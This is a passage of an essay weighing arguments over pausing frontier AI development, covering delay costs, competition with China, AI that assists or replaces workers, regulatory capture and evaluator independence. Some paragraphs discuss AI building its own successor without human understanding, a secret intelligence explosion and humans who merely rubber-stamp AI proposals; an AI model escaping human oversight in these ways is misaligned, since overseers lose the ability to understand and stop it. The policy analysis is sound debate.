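Amodei rejects a pause, while Lifland wants one immediately. Their forecasts can't explain this disagreement, because both take a fast takeoff seriously. They differ more about alignment. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks alignment would take many years of slower progress.

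### What would a delay cost?

Amodei has a personal reason to care about the harm a slowdown could do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei believes, more people will die if a slowdown delays medical advances.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million or so annual deaths, and a pause would delay this by a year. About six million people would die who could have been saved. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion, so the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, this is less than a hundredth of the risk.

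Opponents of a pause can reasonably distrust this kind of arithmetic, because it would justify almost any delay based on a guess that the delay slightly reduces the risk. A pause could also raise the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead, and six million people would still die because of the delay. On the normal-technology view, a pause at the frontier may barely reduce the risk, because people make AI safe through experience of using it.

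Another worry is that a temporary pause would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, likens people with this worry to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never being warm again. She thinks nobody will forget AI's benefits if they are as great as people expect. She seems right that interest in AI would last, but a law can outlast the reasons for it, and restarting would require people to agree that the danger had passed.

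Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest limiting only the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and moving the companies' staff and chips from that research into safety work and spreading existing AI through the economy. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar idea from Kokotajlo, under which companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. This split could appeal to people who expect AI's benefits to come mainly from adoption, because customers would get more of the available computing power.

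### Would China take the lead?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, satirizes the usual argument. The supporter of a pause gives up in exasperation while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one.

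Irving (2026) defends unilateral pauses in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposing that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. The company would then lose at most a limited part of its lead. But it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really slowing down, and Irving concedes that companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

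A lead is also worth less than it seems if China can steal what American companies build. Christiano's pause is meant to fix that problem, so even someone who cares only about competition could support it. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese progress largely depends on copying American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

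In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual agreement. Lifland would also try to slow China down, but only after negotiations failed. Fist and Khan want to extend America's lead while keeping international cooperation possible. A reader objected that extending the lead seems to require more of the frontier research that Fist and Khan want to limit.

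Beliefs about takeoff clearly affect the argument over selling advanced AI chips to China. Lee and Thompson (2026) explain in *The five most important debates in AI right now* that people who imagine AGI as a "machine god" think the country with the best model wins, which is a reason to withhold chips, while people who see AI as more like electricity think the country whose technology the world uses wins, which is a reason to sell them. But both sides also have arguments that don't depend on takeoff. Chips sold to Chinese companies are effectively available to China's army, and refusing to sell them will encourage China to build its own chip industry faster.

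### Should AI replace people or assist them?

Slower progress would delay AI that can do everything people do, but it wouldn't settle whether companies should be trying to build it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson think companies should aim for something else. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson argues that employers still need workers whom AI makes more productive, so those workers can bargain for a share of the gains. Workers whom AI can replace lose that power to the owners of the machines. He also thinks that imitating people is an unambitious goal. Automating every job in ancient Greece, for example, would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery with very little work, but nothing they didn't already know how to make.

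Acemoglu stresses the need to create new tasks for workers. Past technologies took some work away from people but also created new kinds of work, and he thinks wages suffer when companies automate without creating any. Tax policy can encourage this kind of automation. In 2020 he and two co-authors estimated that US taxes took about 25% of income from labor but only about 5% of income from equipment and software. A company could therefore profit from replacing a worker with a machine that was no more productive. Taxing the two more equally would make sense whether takeoff is fast or slow.

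The distinction is hard to apply to AI, because the same coding agent can help one engineer and make a second unnecessary. It also matters less if AI eventually does every task better than a person working with AI. The case for assistance is therefore strongest if AI keeps important weaknesses for a long time, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. On the fast-takeoff view, assistance could still protect workers for a few years, but that protection wouldn't last unless somebody also limited what AI could do.

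The choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them has the largest consequences in AI research. Amodei favors assistance there. He would let AI write code and make chips more efficient, as it has for years, but he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successor without human involvement or understanding.

Narayanan's case for keeping a human bottleneck also supports regulating fully automated AI research. A company that automated all of its own research would remove people from control without having to persuade a hospital, a court or even a customer. In the Asterisk article, he and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

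Progress might still be very fast under a ban on full automation. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled with people still doing the most important parts of the research. A company could also keep a few people in the process who approve whatever the AI proposes. A useful rule would have to specify what those people must understand and what they must be able to stop.

### Who decides?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford but a small company that customizes many models can't. A $5 million assessment, for example, would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one that brings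 in $50 billion.

This is a good argument against applying the same rules to everyone. It is weaker against Amodei's proposal, which is mainly about frontier companies and their most capable models. Exempting everyone else is also risky, because people can download small models and customize them in ways that remove safeguards.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries about capture for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that the rules Amodei proposes would all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would drop them if they got in its way. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them. He adds that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the better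 comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

The job offer to a member of METR's team at Anthropic suggests that the problem is real. But Karpf was writing in September, about a plan that relied heavily on voluntary commitments. In November, Amodei called for laws that would require evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block both releases and internal training. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that only wanted convenient regulation would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

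Mowshowitz himself objects to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, so encouraging others to match them does not justify racing toward superintelligence.

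Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and an OpenAI employee who signed the letter mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A coordinated slowdown may therefore require government involvement even if every company wants to slow down.

Lifland supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models, but he expects bitter disputes because nobody can yet measure the risks well. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research. A cap may be easier to enforce than a rule that each model be safe enough, partly because inspectors can count chips but can't yet measure a model's risks well.

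### Why do Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on so much?

Kokotajlo puts the probability of an intelligence explosion in the next few years above 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10–20%, but they agreed in their conversation with Patel that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

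Much of this follows from the rule that a precaution is worth taking if its downside is smaller than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the harm would otherwise happen. If the downside is 5% as large as the harm, both men should support the precaution. If it is 30% as large, only Kokotajlo should. Planning, security and better relations with China have fairly small downsides, while an immediate pause, which Erdil considers premature, has a large one.

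The timing of a pause matters as well as probability. Patel took the episode's subtitle from an argument in the conversation: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that comes too early could use up political support before the danger is obvious. Amodei's point about 2023 is similar, since researchers learn more from more capable models. If a month of pause during takeoff is worth three months now, waiting is better only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that companies and governments can still stop then. Christiano's argument about stolen models is mostly a reason to think that chance is low.

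A forecast alone doesn't determine whether someone should support a pause. Erdil could become more worried about security and favor a pause without changing his median forecast of 2040, and Kokotajlo could oppose one if he thought it would make a later agreement impossible.

### Does the question itself help AI companies?

Some critics think that asking which direction transformative AI should take, rather than whether AI will be transformative, concedes too much. Salvaggio calls recursive self-improvement a speculative concept attached to another one, the intelligence explosion, and describes the explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom. If everyone discusses how to manage superintelligence, investors may conclude that the companies can build it.

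Salvaggio also cites an experiment in which models tried to do real AI research. The researchers gave them questions from unpublished papers submitted to a major conference. The models had to design and run their own experiments, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The models could do the engineering but were bad at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning approaches that had clearly failed. This is good evidence that they weren't ready to run research by themselves, but weaker evidence about models a year or two from now, or about how much AI already speeds up research that people direct.

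In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) objects that both sides of the takeoff debate, those who predict doom or abundance and those who call AI normal, describe technology as moving in one inevitable direction to which everybody else has to adjust. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers align their work with the interests of owners and government agencies while presenting it as neutral progress. Watters therefore asks who has power over AI, and argues that refusing it must be an option.

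The usual reply is that a substantial probability is enough to justify planning. The employees' letter says only that companies "could be close" to automating AI research. Fist and Khan accept that a shortage of chips or data may keep progress at its current rate, but they still recommend measures that would do little harm if the danger proved small, such as more transparency about automated AI research and greater government expertise. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming could also support these measures, because they would help the government know if one had started.

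This works well for measures with small downsides. But someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 2% can still reasonably reject a pause whose downsides are 5% as large as the harm it might prevent, so the disputed premise still matters for proposals with large downsides. Watters also claims that AI doesn't work as advertised. That remains true of many products, but this autumn's mathematical results make it hard to defend as a general claim.

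The reply doesn't answer Watters's question about power, because even a perfect forecast wouldn't show who should act on it. If the companies set the pace and choose their own evaluators, the public can influence the pace but can't refuse. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training would partly change that, if officials could actually use the power against a company as large as Anthropic.
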